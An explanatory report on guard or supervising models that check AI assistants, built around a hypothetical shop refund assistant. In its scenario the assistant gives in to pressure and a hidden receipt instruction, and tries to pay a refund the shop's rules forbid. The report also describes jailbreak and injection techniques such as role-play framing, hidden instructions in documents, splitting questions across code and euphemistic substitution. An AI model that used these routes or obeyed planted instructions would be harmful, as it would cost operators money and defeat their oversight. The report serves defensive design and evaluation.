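# Supervising models as a guard against manipulation of AI assistants, and when the risk justifies them

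## What a supervising model is and what it guards against

A supervising model is an AI model that checks the inputs, replies or actions of another model, the assistant, and can block or change them. The assistant talks to the public and does the task. Researchers often call the supervising model a guard or a guardrail. *LPG* (2026), a paper on making such models faster, describes the usual sort as a lightweight classifier that screens prompts and responses against a list of unsafe categories. The operator, the organisation that deploys the assistant and sets its rules, may consider a supervising model because people can persuade the assistant to break those rules.

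Suppose a shop puts an assistant on its website to answer questions and issue refunds. The shop allows refunds of up to £100 within 30 days of purchase, once the customer has sent the goods back. It writes these rules as ordinary sentences in the assistant's instructions and gives the assistant a tool that pays out money. Manipulation means getting the assistant to break the rules by telling it something or giving it something to read.

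### Kinds of manipulation

A customer who wants money the rules do not allow might start with a jailbreak, in which the user's own messages get the assistant to produce what it should refuse. The customer typically disguises the request, for example by asking the assistant to play a manager in a training exercise where no limit applies, and then asking the "manager" to approve a real payment. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, are most concerned about the universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most or all forbidden requests in a domain. For the shop, that would be a script that customers share and anyone can paste in to get the same result.

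A prompt injection hides an instruction in material that the assistant processes as part of its job. The shop's assistant may open an emailed receipt or a note on an order, and either can contain an instruction to pay. The customer may not have written that instruction or know it exists. *A Multi-Agent LLM Defense Pipeline Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more broadly. It also counts a user's typed order to ignore the rules, which it calls direct injection, and calls the planted kind indirect. Counting only planted text has the advantage of distinguishing a dishonest customer from an honest one whose document contains a planted instruction.

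Plain social pressure needs no special technique. A customer might say that a colleague on the phone promised the refund, that the money was for a sick child's birthday, and that a bad review is coming, and repeat all this for twenty messages. Honest customers say the same things, so this is the hardest kind of manipulation to define, let alone detect. The pressure also builds up over the conversation. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) have their models judge the full conversation because a reply that looks harmless alone can be harmful given what came before.

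All of these attempts exploit the fact that a language model receives the operator's rules and the customer's words as one run of text, with no hard boundary between them. Hossain and colleagues tried 55 attacks on two undefended models. Attempts to make the assistant delegate its task to another agent worked in all 10 runs, and role-play coercion worked in two-thirds of 30 runs, while blunt orders to override the rules mostly failed. The models date from 2022 and 2023 and the counts are small, so a shop can infer little about a current assistant from the percentages. The ranking of the attacks may still hold better than the percentages, since blunt orders are the easiest attempts to recognise.

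### Constitutional AI

Developers can train an assistant itself to resist manipulation. *Constitutional AI* (2022), by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, describes a way to do this with written rules. Until then, developers had usually made assistants less harmful by paying people to make tens of thousands of comparisons between answers, then training on their choices. Bai and colleagues instead had a model judge harm using a short list of principles, which they called a constitution.

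Bai and colleagues began with an assistant trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts that testers had written to draw out bad answers. In their example, a user wanted to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant named an app for doing so. The researchers then told the same model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and then to rewrite the answer to remove it. The new version advised against the break-in and explained why. They ran this cycle four times per prompt on about 183,000 prompts, each time using a principle drawn at random from a set of 16, and trained a new model on the rewritten answers. The criticisms were often inaccurate, but the first rewrite still removed most of the harm in most cases. With larger models, skipping the criticism made little difference.

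A second stage dealt in preferences. The newly trained model produced two answers to each prompt, and a feedback model received the conversation, one principle and both answers as a multiple-choice question. From the probabilities that the feedback model gave to options A and B, the researchers computed a label:

preference for A = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

A close call therefore produced a label near one half instead of a definite verdict. Bai and colleagues combined these labels with about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness to train a preference model, which scores answers. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the assistant towards high-scoring answers. In comparisons, crowdworkers judged this assistant less harmful than assistants trained on human labels on harm. However, over-trained versions became harsh or added stock reassurances to their replies.

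In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind the behaviour it wants from its model, Claude. The company uses the document at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to generate training conversations and rank possible responses. The document serves the same purpose as the list did, and *Claude's Constitution* describes it as playing a crucial role in training the model and shaping its behaviour directly.

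Both the old method and the new one train the assistant using a feedback model or a preference model before release, but neither method adds a second model at run time, when the shop's customer is typing. The 16 principles dealt with harm in general and did not cover anything like a £100 limit. Bai and colleagues listed resistance to determined attackers as a remaining problem, and Anthropic still warns that Claude's outputs may not always match the constitution. This kind of training gives an operator a better-behaved assistant, but the operator still has to decide whether to check it.

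### Three uses of a constitution

The word "constitution" causes much confusion in this area because it now covers any set of principles or rules, written in ordinary language, that developers train a model on or ask it to apply. Bai and colleagues, for example, used one to train an assistant.

Developers can also use written rules to generate training data for a classifier. Sharma and colleagues wrote a constitution that lists forbidden categories, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as explaining school chemistry. A model without safety training writes example questions and answers for each category. The examples are then translated, paraphrased and rewritten in the form of known jailbreaks. The researchers use them to train a separate model, a constitution-trained classifier, to distinguish forbidden content from permitted content. Its rules are fixed at training,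 so a shop that lowered its refund limit from £100 to £50 would have to generate new examples and retrain the classifier.

The third use skips that step and gives the text to a supervising model during the conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two freely downloadable models that interpret a developer's own policy in this way. The guard in *ConsisGuard* (2026) receives a "safety constitution" along with a prompt or response, and returns a rationale and a decision. The operator changes the policy by editing the document. Some developers train models specifically to follow policy changes. The training data for *AdaGuard* (2026) include pairs in which the conversation stays the same while a permission, threshold or exception in the policy changes, and the correct verdict changes where the new rule requires it. An £80 refund that passes under the shop's £100 limit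 should fail under a £50 limit.

Operators may underestimate how much text such a model needs. Berlin and Swanda, who work at Cisco, wrote a constitution of over 300 lines for harassment alone. They use it to label conversations rather than block them, but the reading task is the same. When two leading models, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, used a paragraph-length definition to judge whether conversations contained harassing content, they disagreed on 47 of every 1,000. With the full constitution, they disagreed on fewer than two. Agreement does not prove that either model is right, but a shop that writes only "refuse suspicious refunds" will get verdicts that depend on which model it uses.

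"Coordinator layer" has no established definition. People usually mean a supervising model that reads the rules during the conversation and decides whether to send each request to the assistant, refuse it or refer it to a member of staff. Sometimes they mean a constitution-trained classifier in the same position. Hossain and colleagues use "coordinator" more narrowly, for a model that screens the user's message and either passes it to the assistant or returns a standard refusal. In their design, a separate guard checks the reply.

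### Where the layer can sit

A check that runs before the assistant, like that coordinator, keeps flagged messages from reaching the model they were meant to mislead. But it has only the message to go on. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who scattered a forbidden question across harmless-looking pieces of computer code and asked the assistant to reassemble it. Similarly, in the shop, a check that covers only the customer's typed messages misses the contents of any receipt the assistant opens halfway through the conversation.

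A supervising model can check the assistant's reply before the customer gets it. Sharma and colleagues built theirs to score the answer as the assistant produces it, so that the system can cut a bad answer off midway. This kind of check can miss an attack if it covers only the reply. Cunningham and colleagues report that attackers told the assistant to refer to dangerous chemicals as food flavourings, and the output then looked harmless to a classifier that had not been given the question. Likewise, a shop's reply of "Approved, as you asked" looks harmless without the customer's request. The assistant may also have already sent the money by the time its reply is checked.

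Checking the whole exchange closes some of these gaps. Cunningham and colleagues' classifier evaluates each part of the reply together with the conversation that led to it. *RePolicy* (2026) also includes the rest of the record of what an assistant did, such as its tool calls and what the tools returned. Its guard starts with short descriptions of the available policies, selects those that seem to apply, and checks their full text before giving a verdict. A shop could store its rules for refunds, deliveries and personal data as separate policies.

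A supervising model can also check the assistant's actions before they take effect. *MobileGrail* (2026) does this for assistants that operate phone apps. Its guard judges each step, and its training policy covers what the user authorised, what effect the step has and when it becomes final. In the shop, the guard would check a refund after the assistant decides to issue it and before the money is sent. An operator who worries more about losing money than about an embarrassing reply could check only refunds and let replies go out unchecked. The check is still a model's judgement, unlike a fixed limit, which is a rule, such as a spending cap, that ordinary software enforces whatever anyone writes.

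### Two ways of being wrong

Wherever it sits, a supervising model can miss a manipulator or stop an honest customer. The detection rate is the share of manipulative items that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags by mistake. Suppose the shop has 10,000 conversations a day, of which 20 are attempts at manipulation (the numbers are invented):

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
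|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 50 | 9,930 | 9,980 |

The detection rate is 18 out of 20, or 90%, and the false-positive rate is 50 out of 9,980, or about 0.5%. Even so, nearly three in four of the flagged customers did nothing wrong, because honest customers are so much more numerous. Many supervising models produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold for a flag. A lower threshold catches more manipulators but also stops more honest people.

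For comparison, Sharma and colleagues' classifiers added refusals on 0.38% of real traffic to Claude, and Cunningham and colleagues' later system flagged 0.05%. On the shop's traffic, those rates would mean 38 and 5 conversations a day. The shop may not achieve rates this low, because those classifiers look for weapons information, which hardly any ordinary user asks about. The shop's assistant gets refund requests all day, and the dishonest ones look like the honest ones.

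The detection rate also depends on what counts as manipulative. Berlin and Swanda score intent (an attempt to cause or obtain harm) separately from content (harmful material that appears in the conversation). A customer who tries a jailbreak and is refused shows only intent. A shop that wants to stop bad refunds can ignore him, but a shop that wants to find repeat offenders has to count him, so they would report different detection rates for the same model.

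The harm a false positive does depends on what the flag triggers. In Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage design, a classifier that uses little compute passes roughly a tenth of all traffic to a more accurate one, so a flag at the first stage only leads to a second check. The shop could likewise hold a flagged refund for staff to review, so that an honest customer waits an hour but still gets the refund. Blocking outright does more harm when the flag is wrong, and Berlin and Swanda observe that customers switch off a moderation system that blocks too many legitimate conversations.

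Some people think an operator like this shop should add the supervising model, because a separate check can stop manipulation that has got past the assistant. Others would leave it out, because a well-trained assistant may resist well enough alone and a second model adds delay and expense and wrongly refuses some customers. Others would rely on fixed limits, so that the assistant cannot pay out more than the shop can afford to lose, even if it is fooled every time.

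## The case for placing a second model over the assistant

The argument for a second model starts from a conflict in the assistant's job. The operator wants the assistant to help customers and also to notice when one is trying to cheat. Suppose a customer wants £240 back for a coat she bought 47 days ago, and both the amount and the date break the shop's rules. She says a member of staff promised her the refund by phone, mentions her child's birthday, and asks again each time the assistant declines. The only reply that would please her breaks the rules, and the assistant has to choose its answer while she is still arguing. With human staff, many shops handle this by having a manager approve exceptions out of the customer's hearing. Defenders of a supervising model want the same separation of duties in software.

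### Separated duties

There is some evidence that a model judges differently when nobody is arguing with it. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) collected answers, with reasoning, from a range of models on questions from five multiple-choice datasets. Where two models disagreed, it tested whether one would adopt the other's answer. The rival answer was either presented as a user's reply in the conversation or shown together with the model's own answer, and in the second case the model had to pick the more accurate of the two. The models adopted the rival answer more often when it came from a user. They were more likely to adopt it when the user gave detailed reasoning, even if that reasoning led to a wrong answer. Casual remarks, such as telling the model what the answer should be, influenced them more than formal critiques did.

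The same model took both roles, so the difference comes from how it encountered the disagreement, not from how capable it is. This supports separating duties, because it suggests a shop could run one model twice and still gain something. But the test was quite different from a refund desk. The model's first answer was wrong in about half the pairs, so giving way was often correct. Nobody was trying to extract money, and the models date from 2024 and 2025.

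The customer's pleading is closer to the subject of *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), which compares a model's independent evaluation of a post with its reply when the same text arrives as a user's message. The paper finds that emotional context makes models more sycophantic. It counts only changes of stance, such as endorsing an opinion the model had criticised in its evaluation, and ignores a warmer tone. Changes of stance are what should worry the shop, since a reply can sympathise about a birthday and still refuse the refund.

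A supervising model that reads the whole conversation still sees the customer's pleading, but its task is to judge that text rather than reply to the customer. To set this up, Berlin and Swanda put the constitution and the conversation between unique markers, and tell the model to treat everything inside as data and ignore any attempt there to change its role. This defense still relies on instructions to a language model, and the same text could mislead both the supervisor and the assistant.

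Defenders also point out that the operator can update a supervising model without retraining the assistant. This matters to a shop that rents its assistant from an AI company and cannot retrain it. If the supervising model reads its rules during the conversation, the shop can add a rule the same day that customers start sharing a new script. The advantage is limited, because the shop could also add the rule to the assistant's own instructions. However, that may also change how the assistant handles deliveries or complaints, while a new rule for the supervising model affects only its verdicts.

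The other benefit is a record that staff can review. Berlin and Swanda have their models return a reason of under 200 characters, separate yes-or-no labels for intent and content, and a confidence score from 1 to 5. The two labels help staff sort the log. For example, a yes for content and a no for intent can mean that harmful material came in through a document the assistant opened. If both labels are yes and the assistant itself produced the material, the safeguards failed. In the invented example, the shop flags 68 of its 10,000 daily conversations, so staff can read about 480 short records a week instead of 70,000 transcripts. The stated reasons need some caution, because a model can give a plausible reason that had little to do with its verdict.

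### A pipeline with a coordinator and a guard

Hossain and colleagues built a multi-agent pipeline that puts these duties in a fixed order. Ordinary software first receives the customer's message and routes it to the coordinator. The coordinator consults the operator's rules in a policy store and classifies the message as safe or as an attack. It treats quoted text, computer code and encoded strings as untrusted and looks for attempts to make the assistant hand its task to another agent. If it flags the message, the customer gets a fixed refusal, the system logs the attempt, and the assistant never receives the message.

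A message that passes goes to the assistant, which writes an answer. The guard then checks the answer against the policy store, removes sensitive strings and enforces the required format. The answer goes through two further holding stages with extra checks, and the system logs the exchange before releasing the answer. Hossain and colleagues also built a simpler version that has no coordinator and relies on the guard alone.

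Their 55 attacks fall into eight groups. The largest is 12 direct orders to ignore the rules, and the smallest is three attempts spread over several messages. The researchers ran the attacks 400 times in all, half of them with the defences switched off:

| Defence | Successful attacks with it off | Successful attacks with it on |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based filter | 30 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Coordinator pipeline | 10 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
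| Guard only | 15 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The first row undermines these perfect results as evidence for a second model. The filter in that row is ordinary pattern-matching software, and its patterns come from the attack dataset itself. The filter stopped every attack, so the test was too easy to show whether a model adds anything to a list of known phrases. Hossain and colleagues conclude that comprehensive detection mattered more than a sophisticated architecture.

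The test is also small. The coordinator faced 15 different attacks, repeated to make 50 runs. The researchers chose these attacks, so they were not a random sample of everything customers might try. Even if they had been, stopping all 15 would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 18% (at 95% confidence). The published examples also have little in common with a customer arguing about a coat. They include requests to print the system's settings and to add a secret fourth bullet point to a list.

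Hossain and colleagues state that harmless requests still worked but give no counts, which matter because a coordinator that refused every message would also have scored zero in the right-hand column. Nobody in the test changed an attack after it failed, so the results don't show how well the pipeline would handle attackers who adapt. The 0% is therefore not a reliable forecast for a shop, but the experiment does show that developers can build the arrangement and that it stops known, mostly blunt attacks on two old models.

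Other developers report similar results from a similar idea. *Personalized Constitutionally Aligned Agentic Superego* (Watson, 2025) describes a "superego" agent that applies a chosen constitution over other models, and reports that it reduced harm scores on standard benchmarks by up to 98.3%. With one assistant, the system refused every request in a set of harmful tasks. The assistants are more recent and the tests more widely used, so this result is stronger evidence than a score on 15 home-made attacks. But a benchmark is a fixed list of requests, while a shop's customers can try again after a refusal.

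OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* illustrates layered checks with a diagram in which a user tells the assistant to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000. One small model checks that the message is relevant and another that it is safe, alongside a moderation service and plain software rules such as length limits and banned words. The assistant can call the refund function only if the combined result is safe. The guide also recommends rating each tool by how much money is at stake and whether the action can be undone, then using the rating to trigger extra checks. This is design advice without test results, but it suggests that refunds are a suitable place for a supervising model.

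### Writing and repairing the constitution

A coordinator can only be as good as the rules in its policy store, and most operators don't have usable rules. Berlin and Swanda found their own company's definition of harassment in three places: a two-paragraph public description, a workbook of human reviewers' rulings on difficult cases, and a prompt buried in software. The three contradicted each other on questions such as whether criticising a public figure's work counts as harassment. Berlin and Swanda merged them into one document and added a ruling on each contradiction. A shop would probably find similar contradictions between its returns page, its staff handbook and what its longest-serving employee does in practice.

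Each of their constitutions has ten parts. The most important are the required elements, which the model checks in order. For harassment, these are a real target, hostile personal intent and targeting behaviour, and the model must not flag a conversation unless all three are present. Other parts list similar cases that fall inside or outside the rule, give worked examples with reasons, and set how cautiously to flag when the evidence is unclear. For refunds, the required elements might be an amount of £100 or less, a purchase within 30 days, and goods the customer has sent back.

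The document then goes through repeated repair:

1. Several models from different companies label the same few hundred real conversations using the constitution.
2. Software picks out the conversations on which they disagree. An AI tool traces each disagreement to the section that failed to settle it and drafts a narrow change.
3. A person accepts, edits or rejects the change.
4. The models label the same conversations again, to confirm that the change settled the disagreement and broke nothing else.

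Berlin and Swanda treat disagreement between models as a sign that the document is incomplete, rather than letting the majority decide which is right. Suppose two models read "sent back" differently, so that one accepts a customer's statement that she has posted the coat and the other waits for the warehouse to scan it. The shop picks one reading and writes it down, and later cases follow it. Using models from different companies matters because models from one family can share a bias and agree on a wrong reading.

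With the first harassment constitution, the model missed 65% of the conversations that human annotators had labelled as harassment in a public test set. Of its 26 misses, 17 were requests to invent defamatory material about named politicians, which the constitution excluded as political criticism. Specialists then made a series of small repairs to the document, which was over 300 lines long. The false-positive rate fell from 1.7% to 1.2%, and the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of real cases found and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.47 to 0.65. But the model still missed 48% of the conversations labelled as harassment.

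Whether the annotators were right is another matter. Berlin and Swanda gave the same constitutions to three people and to three leading models (GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1), then counted how often each trio failed to agree on whether a user intended harm. The figures are per 1,000 conversations, from a test set of 392:

| Category | Three people not unanimous | Three models not unanimous |
|---|---|---|
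| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

The models agreed more often in every category, but only the gap on non-violent crime is large. Much of that gap may come from the constitution's rule that piracy is a crime, since about 100 of the conversations resembled a request to download a copyrighted film for free. In Berlin and Swanda's example, three of four annotators let the request through, apparently because they did not think of piracy as a real crime. People also tended to choose one category when several applied. The models followed the constitution more literally, which is what a shop wants if the constitution states the shop's policy correctly.

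After the repairs, 191 disagreements remained across the three leading models on a separate set of real conversations. In most of those that Berlin and Swanda checked by hand, each model had cited a different rule from the same document, and the answer depended on how suspicious to be of the user. The shop has this problem with the customer's phone call. A model can't tell from the text whether anyone made the promise, and a general instruction to be cautious doesn't settle it. The shop needs a specific rule, for instance that a promise counts only if staff recorded it on the order.

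A shop also can't rely on just the cheapest model to apply a long constitution. On harassment, the smallest model in the study, GPT-5.4 Nano, disagreed with Opus 4.6 several times as often as the larger models did. Across the study, 93% of its disagreements with Opus came from flagging too much, often because it reacted to a harmful word without applying the exceptions. But the smaller of OpenAI's two downloadable safeguard models mostly matched the leading models. All of this work concerned labelling harmful conversations after the fact. The method is a good way for a shop to write refund rules, but nobody has shown that live refund decisions would reach the same level of agreement.

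### Advising instead of blocking

An operator who fears turning away honest customers can have the second model advise the assistant and let the assistant decide. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) proposes this because a guard with stricter rules than the operator's will refuse requests that the operator wants to allow. The guard labels the customer's message harmful or harmless and adds a short explanation. A plainly harmless message goes to the assistant unchanged. Otherwise, the assistant answers the message with the guard's explanation attached. For example, the explanation could be that the customer is relying on a phone promise that isn't recorded in the order.

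The guard, GuardAdvisor, is a small model that Huang and colleagues trained on about 200,000 examples. After the first stage of training, it classified 97.78% of harmful messages correctly but only 68.99% of harmless ones. The second stage used a wider range of harmless data and rewarded correct labels accompanied by matching explanations. Accuracy then fell to 85.95% on harmful messages and rose to 95.08% on harmless ones. In the same test, Llama Guard 4, a widely available blocking model, scored 94.21% on harmful messages and 64.35% on harmless ones.

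At the rates reported for GuardAdvisor, aעsupervising model would catch about 17 of the 20 manipulation attempts in the shop's hypothetical daily traffic and wrongly flag up to 490 of the 9,980 harmless conversations. The best argument for this design is that these false alarms may do little harm as notes to the assistant, whereas refusing 490 harmless conversations a day would be intolerable.

Flagged messages do cost time, because the assistant has to process them again with the advice attached. Huang and colleagues measured average response times for two small assistants, with different shares of harmful messages in the traffic:

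| Harmful share | Llama-3.1-8B, without and with advice | Qwen2.5-7B, without and with advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 841.7 ms, 864.2 ms (+2.67%) | 1,010.4 ms, 1,033.2 ms (+2.26%) |
| 1% | 838.1 ms, 864.6 ms (+3.16%) | 1,008.3 ms, 1,038.2 ms (+2.96%) |
| 5% | 822.2 ms, 866.4 ms (+5.38%) | 999.1 ms, 1,060.2 ms (+6.12%) |
| 10% | 802.2 ms, 868.6 ms (+8.27%) | 987.6 ms, 1,087.8 ms (+10.14%) |

When few messages are harmful, nearly all the extra time comes from the guard reading each message, which takes about 22 milliseconds. But these averages appear to leave out second passes on harmless messages. If the guard wrongly flagged 5% of harmless traffic, the repeated answers alone would add about 40 milliseconds to the Llama average, nearly twice the increase in the first row. A shop with very few manipulators should therefore expect an overhead nearer 8% than 3%. The system also attaches advice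 to some harmless messages, such as those with many typing errors, which would raise the overhead further. Even so, a fraction of a second matters little to someone waiting for a refund.

Huang and colleagues suggest reducing the delay by starting both models at once. The assistant begins its answer while the guard reads the message, and the system stops the assistant and restarts it with advice only if the guard objects. This needs more memory. It also works only while the assistant is writing text, since stopping the assistant can't reverse a payment it has already sent.

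Safety under this design depends on whether the assistant follows the advice. Huang and colleagues put a bound on the extra risk compared with blocking:

risk with advice ≤ risk with blocking + β × probability of a harmful flag

Here β is the largest share of flagged requests on which the assistant breaks the rules despite the guard's advice. If software forces a refusal whenever the guard flags a message, β is zero and the design becomes an ordinary blocking guard. Otherwise someone has to measure β. Huang and colleagues argue that clear explanations should make it very small, but they do not report a figure. If β were 10%, the shop's assistant would still break the rules on one or two of the 17 attempts correctly flagged each day.

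The measured improvements from GuardAdvisor's notes were on noisy text, where an automated judge preferred the assistant's new answer in 63.11% of cases, and on honesty about the assistant's own limits, where it did so in 68.79%. Neither test involved a user trying to get round the rules. The evidence that advice reduces needless refusals consists of worked examples. The published template also puts the advice directly after the user's message in the same prompt, so a customer could type a fake note from the guard approving the refund, and the assistant would have to choose between two notes. Advice suits cases where the worry is an overcautious guard, but it is a poor last defence once a customer has persuaded the assistant to break the rules.

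### Google's check on browser actions

Google takes this separation further in Chrome's AI agent, which clicks and types on websites for a user. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the design. One model, the planner, reads web pages and proposes the next action. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether the action serves the user's stated goal. If the critic approves, the browser carries out the action. If the critic rejects it, the planner receives feedback and tries another plan. After repeated failures, the planner can hand control back to the user.

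The critic receives only metadata about each proposed action and no unfiltered web content, so an instruction hidden in a product review can mislead the planner but cannot reach the critic directly. Parker says the critic has less context but also a simpler job. This is the strongest version of separated duties because it removes the manipulative text from the second model's input instead of telling the model to ignore it. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) still described the critic as part of Chrome's auto browse feature.

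Google has not published success rates for the critic in either account, so its use in Chrome shows that the design is practical but not how well it works. The browser also scans pages for planted instructions, restricts which sites the agent can use, and is meant to ask the user before a purchase or payment. Google offers up to $20,000 to researchers who demonstrate a serious breach of these defences.

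Before copying the design, the shop would have to make the critic check each action against the shop's rules, using facts from the shop's own records. Chrome's critic is designed to protect a trusted user from manipulation by web pages, so it checks each action against what the user asked for. At the shop, the user may be the manipulator, and a critic that checked only the customer's request would approve the £240 refund because she asked for it.

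### One refund request from start to finish

Suppose the customer writes that she wants £240 back for the coat and that someone promised it by phone. The coordinator checks her message against the policy store, finds an ordinary refund request, and lets it through. If she had pasted in a script about a training exercise with no refund limit, the coordinator might have refused the message. In the advising version, the coordinator would attach a note that an unrecorded promise doesn't count.

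The assistant looks up the order and opens the receipt she forwarded, which contains a hidden instruction for any AI system to approve the refund. The coordinator read only the typed message, so it never screened the instruction. After this instruction and ten more messages about the birthday, the assistant gives in and tries to issue the refund.

Before any money moves, a model called the action check reviews the payment request. It receives the amount, the purchase date, the warehouse's record of the return and the refund rules, but none of the conversation. It rejects the payment because £240 is over the limit and 47 days is too late, and it returns those reasons to the assistant. The assistant writes a new reply that declines the refund and offers to ask staff about the phone call. The guard checks that the reply promises no money and reveals nothing about other customers. The log keeps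 the blocked payment, the reasons and the text of the receipt, so staff can later check whether other customers have sent the same hidden line.

The decisive check here only compared two numbers with two limits, so ordinary software could have made it. A model becomes useful when the rule requires reading. Suppose instead that the coat cost £80, the customer bought it 20 days ago, and the warehouse has no record of its return. She sends a photograph of a courier's slip and says the parcel must have gone missing. Under the shop's constitution, a slip might be acceptable if it shows the right address and a date after the purchase, and a supervising model could apply that rule to the photograph. But the model would then have to look at evidence from the customer, who could have forged the slip or written an instruction on it.

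## The case for leaving the second model out

A second model would have little to protect if the shop's assistant only answered questions from the help pages and could not look up orders or pay anyone. The customer with the £240 coat might still persuade it to say she was owed a refund. She might cause trouble by holding the shop to that promise, but a member of staff would check the date and the amount before paying.

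No operator seems to have published an account of considering a supervising model and deciding against it, and operators have little reason to publish one. The case for leaving it out must therefore be partly inferred from related decisions. The most useful sources are the British government, which has documented the checks on its own public assistant in some detail, and AI developers who advise customers on when extra models are worth having.

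### GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat answers questions about tax, benefits, driving and other government business in the British government's mobile app. The Government Digital Service (GDS), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), built it and now runs it on Anthropic's Claude models. According to DSIT's transparency record, *GOV.UK Chat* (October 2025), the assistant makes no decisions and takes no actions for users. It restates published guidance and links to the pages it used.

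The record gives the outline of how the system handles a question. Two later accounts, the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) and the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, fill in the checks. The steps are roughly these:

1. Ordinary software searches the question for patterns that look like a phone number, an email address or a card number. If it finds one, it rejects the question and tells the user.
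2. A language model reads the question and returns a pass or a fail, depending on whether it looks like a jailbreak.
3. A language model also sorts the question by intent, for example as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that guidance can answer. It then picks a response strategy from a fixed set.
4. If guidance can answer the question, the system searches about 100,000 GOV.UK pages for relevant passages, and Claude writes an answer from them.
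5. A further model call checks the answer against a numbered list of rules, on matters such as personal data, illegal activity and political rhetoric. It returns an all-clear or the numbers of the rules that the answer broke. The user gets the answer only if it passes.

GDS keeps the questions and answers for 12 months, and its staff have an administration tool that highlights malicious use.

GOV.UK Chat does use supervising models, with one check before the answer and one after. The sorting step also does part of a coordinator's job, because it decides whether a question gets a full answer. The record lists only one language model, Claude Sonnet 4, so the checks were probably fresh calls to the model that wrote the answers. GDS took a middle course by using model checks but limiting how many there are.

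The Government Digital Service's *Output guardrails* (2024) shows how it set that limit. This is an internal decision record from July 2024, when the assistant still ran on OpenAI's models. Testers had deliberately tried to make the assistant misbehave, a practice called red-teaming, and had found problems that the team did not believe better instructions could fix. The team agreed that it needed a check on answers and compared three ways to build one:

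| Option | Advantages listed | Drawbacks listed |
|---|---|---|
| Several model calls, one for each rule | Transparent, flexible | Slower, dearer, more likely to hit usage limits |
| One model call covering all the rules | Faster, cheaper | Less transparent, and a complicated prompt might fail |
| A model trained specially for the job | Accurate, tailored | Running costs, retraining, a large training set |

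The team chose the single call because tests had shown good accuracy at lower cost and delay, and a live pilot was close. The team dropped the specially trained model without finishing the comparison, and noted that it would therefore have no evidence on which was better. Of the documents GDS has published, this one comes closest to weighing a heavier layer and deciding against it. The reasons were practical, and a team with more time or a bigger budget might have chosen differently.

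The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that users asked about 26,500 questions across two pilots, and that the safeguards prevented all 508 jailbreak attempts. A government minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, gave Parliament the same account of the second pilot in a written answer, which Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces. Her department runs the service, so her answer is not independent confirmation.

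No successes in 508 attempts is much better evidence than no successes in 15. But even if the 508 were a fair sample of what people will try, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.6% (at 95% confidence). The count also includes only recognised attempts, so it may leave out subtle jailbreaks that worked.

The government's AI Security Institute and the testers in a separate IT health check both tried to jailbreak GDS's assistant. DSIT reports that both found it resilient overall but warned that nobody can guarantee every attempt will fail.

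The Government Digital Service had already told the public this in *GOV.UK Chat* (2024), before the first pilot. It justified going ahead on the grounds that harmful output would reach only people who set out to produce it, and that someone asking an ordinary question was very unlikely to encounter any. That reasoning holds for an assistant that only sends text back to the person using it. GOV.UK Chat also draws its answers from government pages, so anyone trying to plant an instruction would first have to get it onto GOV.UK. The full refund assistant lacks this protection because it opens receipts that anyone can send.

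A jailbreak can still embarrass the operator, for example if a user gets a government assistant to insult a minister and shares a screenshot. GDS lists "reputational safety" among the six qualities it measures. But embarrassment is a smaller loss than a wrong payment, so an operator can reasonably accept more risk of it.

### What the assistant refuses unaided

An operator can also argue that the assistant already refuses most abuse. Blunt orders mostly failed even against the old, undefended models that Hossain and colleagues tested, and developers have since put a lot of work into training models to refuse.

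Suppose the assistant in the invented example refuses 19 of the day's 20 manipulation attempts unaided. The second model can then prevent at most one bad outcome a day, while still flagging 50 honest customers. If the assistant refuses only 10, the second model might prevent nine, on the generous assumption that its 90% detection rate holds for the harder attempts that get past the assistant. At the same detection rate, the second model's benefit depends on how often people manipulate the assistant successfully when it works alone, which many operators have never measured.

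The GOV.UK Chat figures don't show how much the checks add either, because the 508 failed attempts were made against the whole system and GDS has not published how many of them the assistant would have refused with the checks switched off. The 2024 red-teaming counts against relying on the assistant alone, since its results persuaded the team to add the output check. But the assistant then ran on a different company's model, and the same attacks might fail against today's. An operator can measure what the second model adds by running a set of attacks with it off and then on. The set should include attacks that the operator's own testers have written for its own rules, because a standard list of jailbreaks won't cover rules such as those on refund dates.

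### The simplicity rule

Engineers make a more general form of this argument. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024) recommends finding the simplest design that works and adding complexity only when it demonstrably improves the results. It draws on work with dozens of teams, the most successful of which used simple patterns rather than elaborate frameworks. For many applications, a single model call is enough if the prompt includes relevant documents and a few examples.

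Anthropic's later *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)*, from January 2026, is blunter about the drawbacks. It describes teams that spent months building systems of several cooperating models, only to find that a better prompt for one model worked equally well. Each added model is another thing that can fail, another set of prompts to maintain and another source of unexpected behaviour. In Anthropic's tests, such systems typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens (the fragments of text AI companies charge for) as a single model. OpenAI likewise recommends getting as much as possible out of one agent before adding others. Both companies earn money from tokens, so their advice to use fewer deserves some weight.

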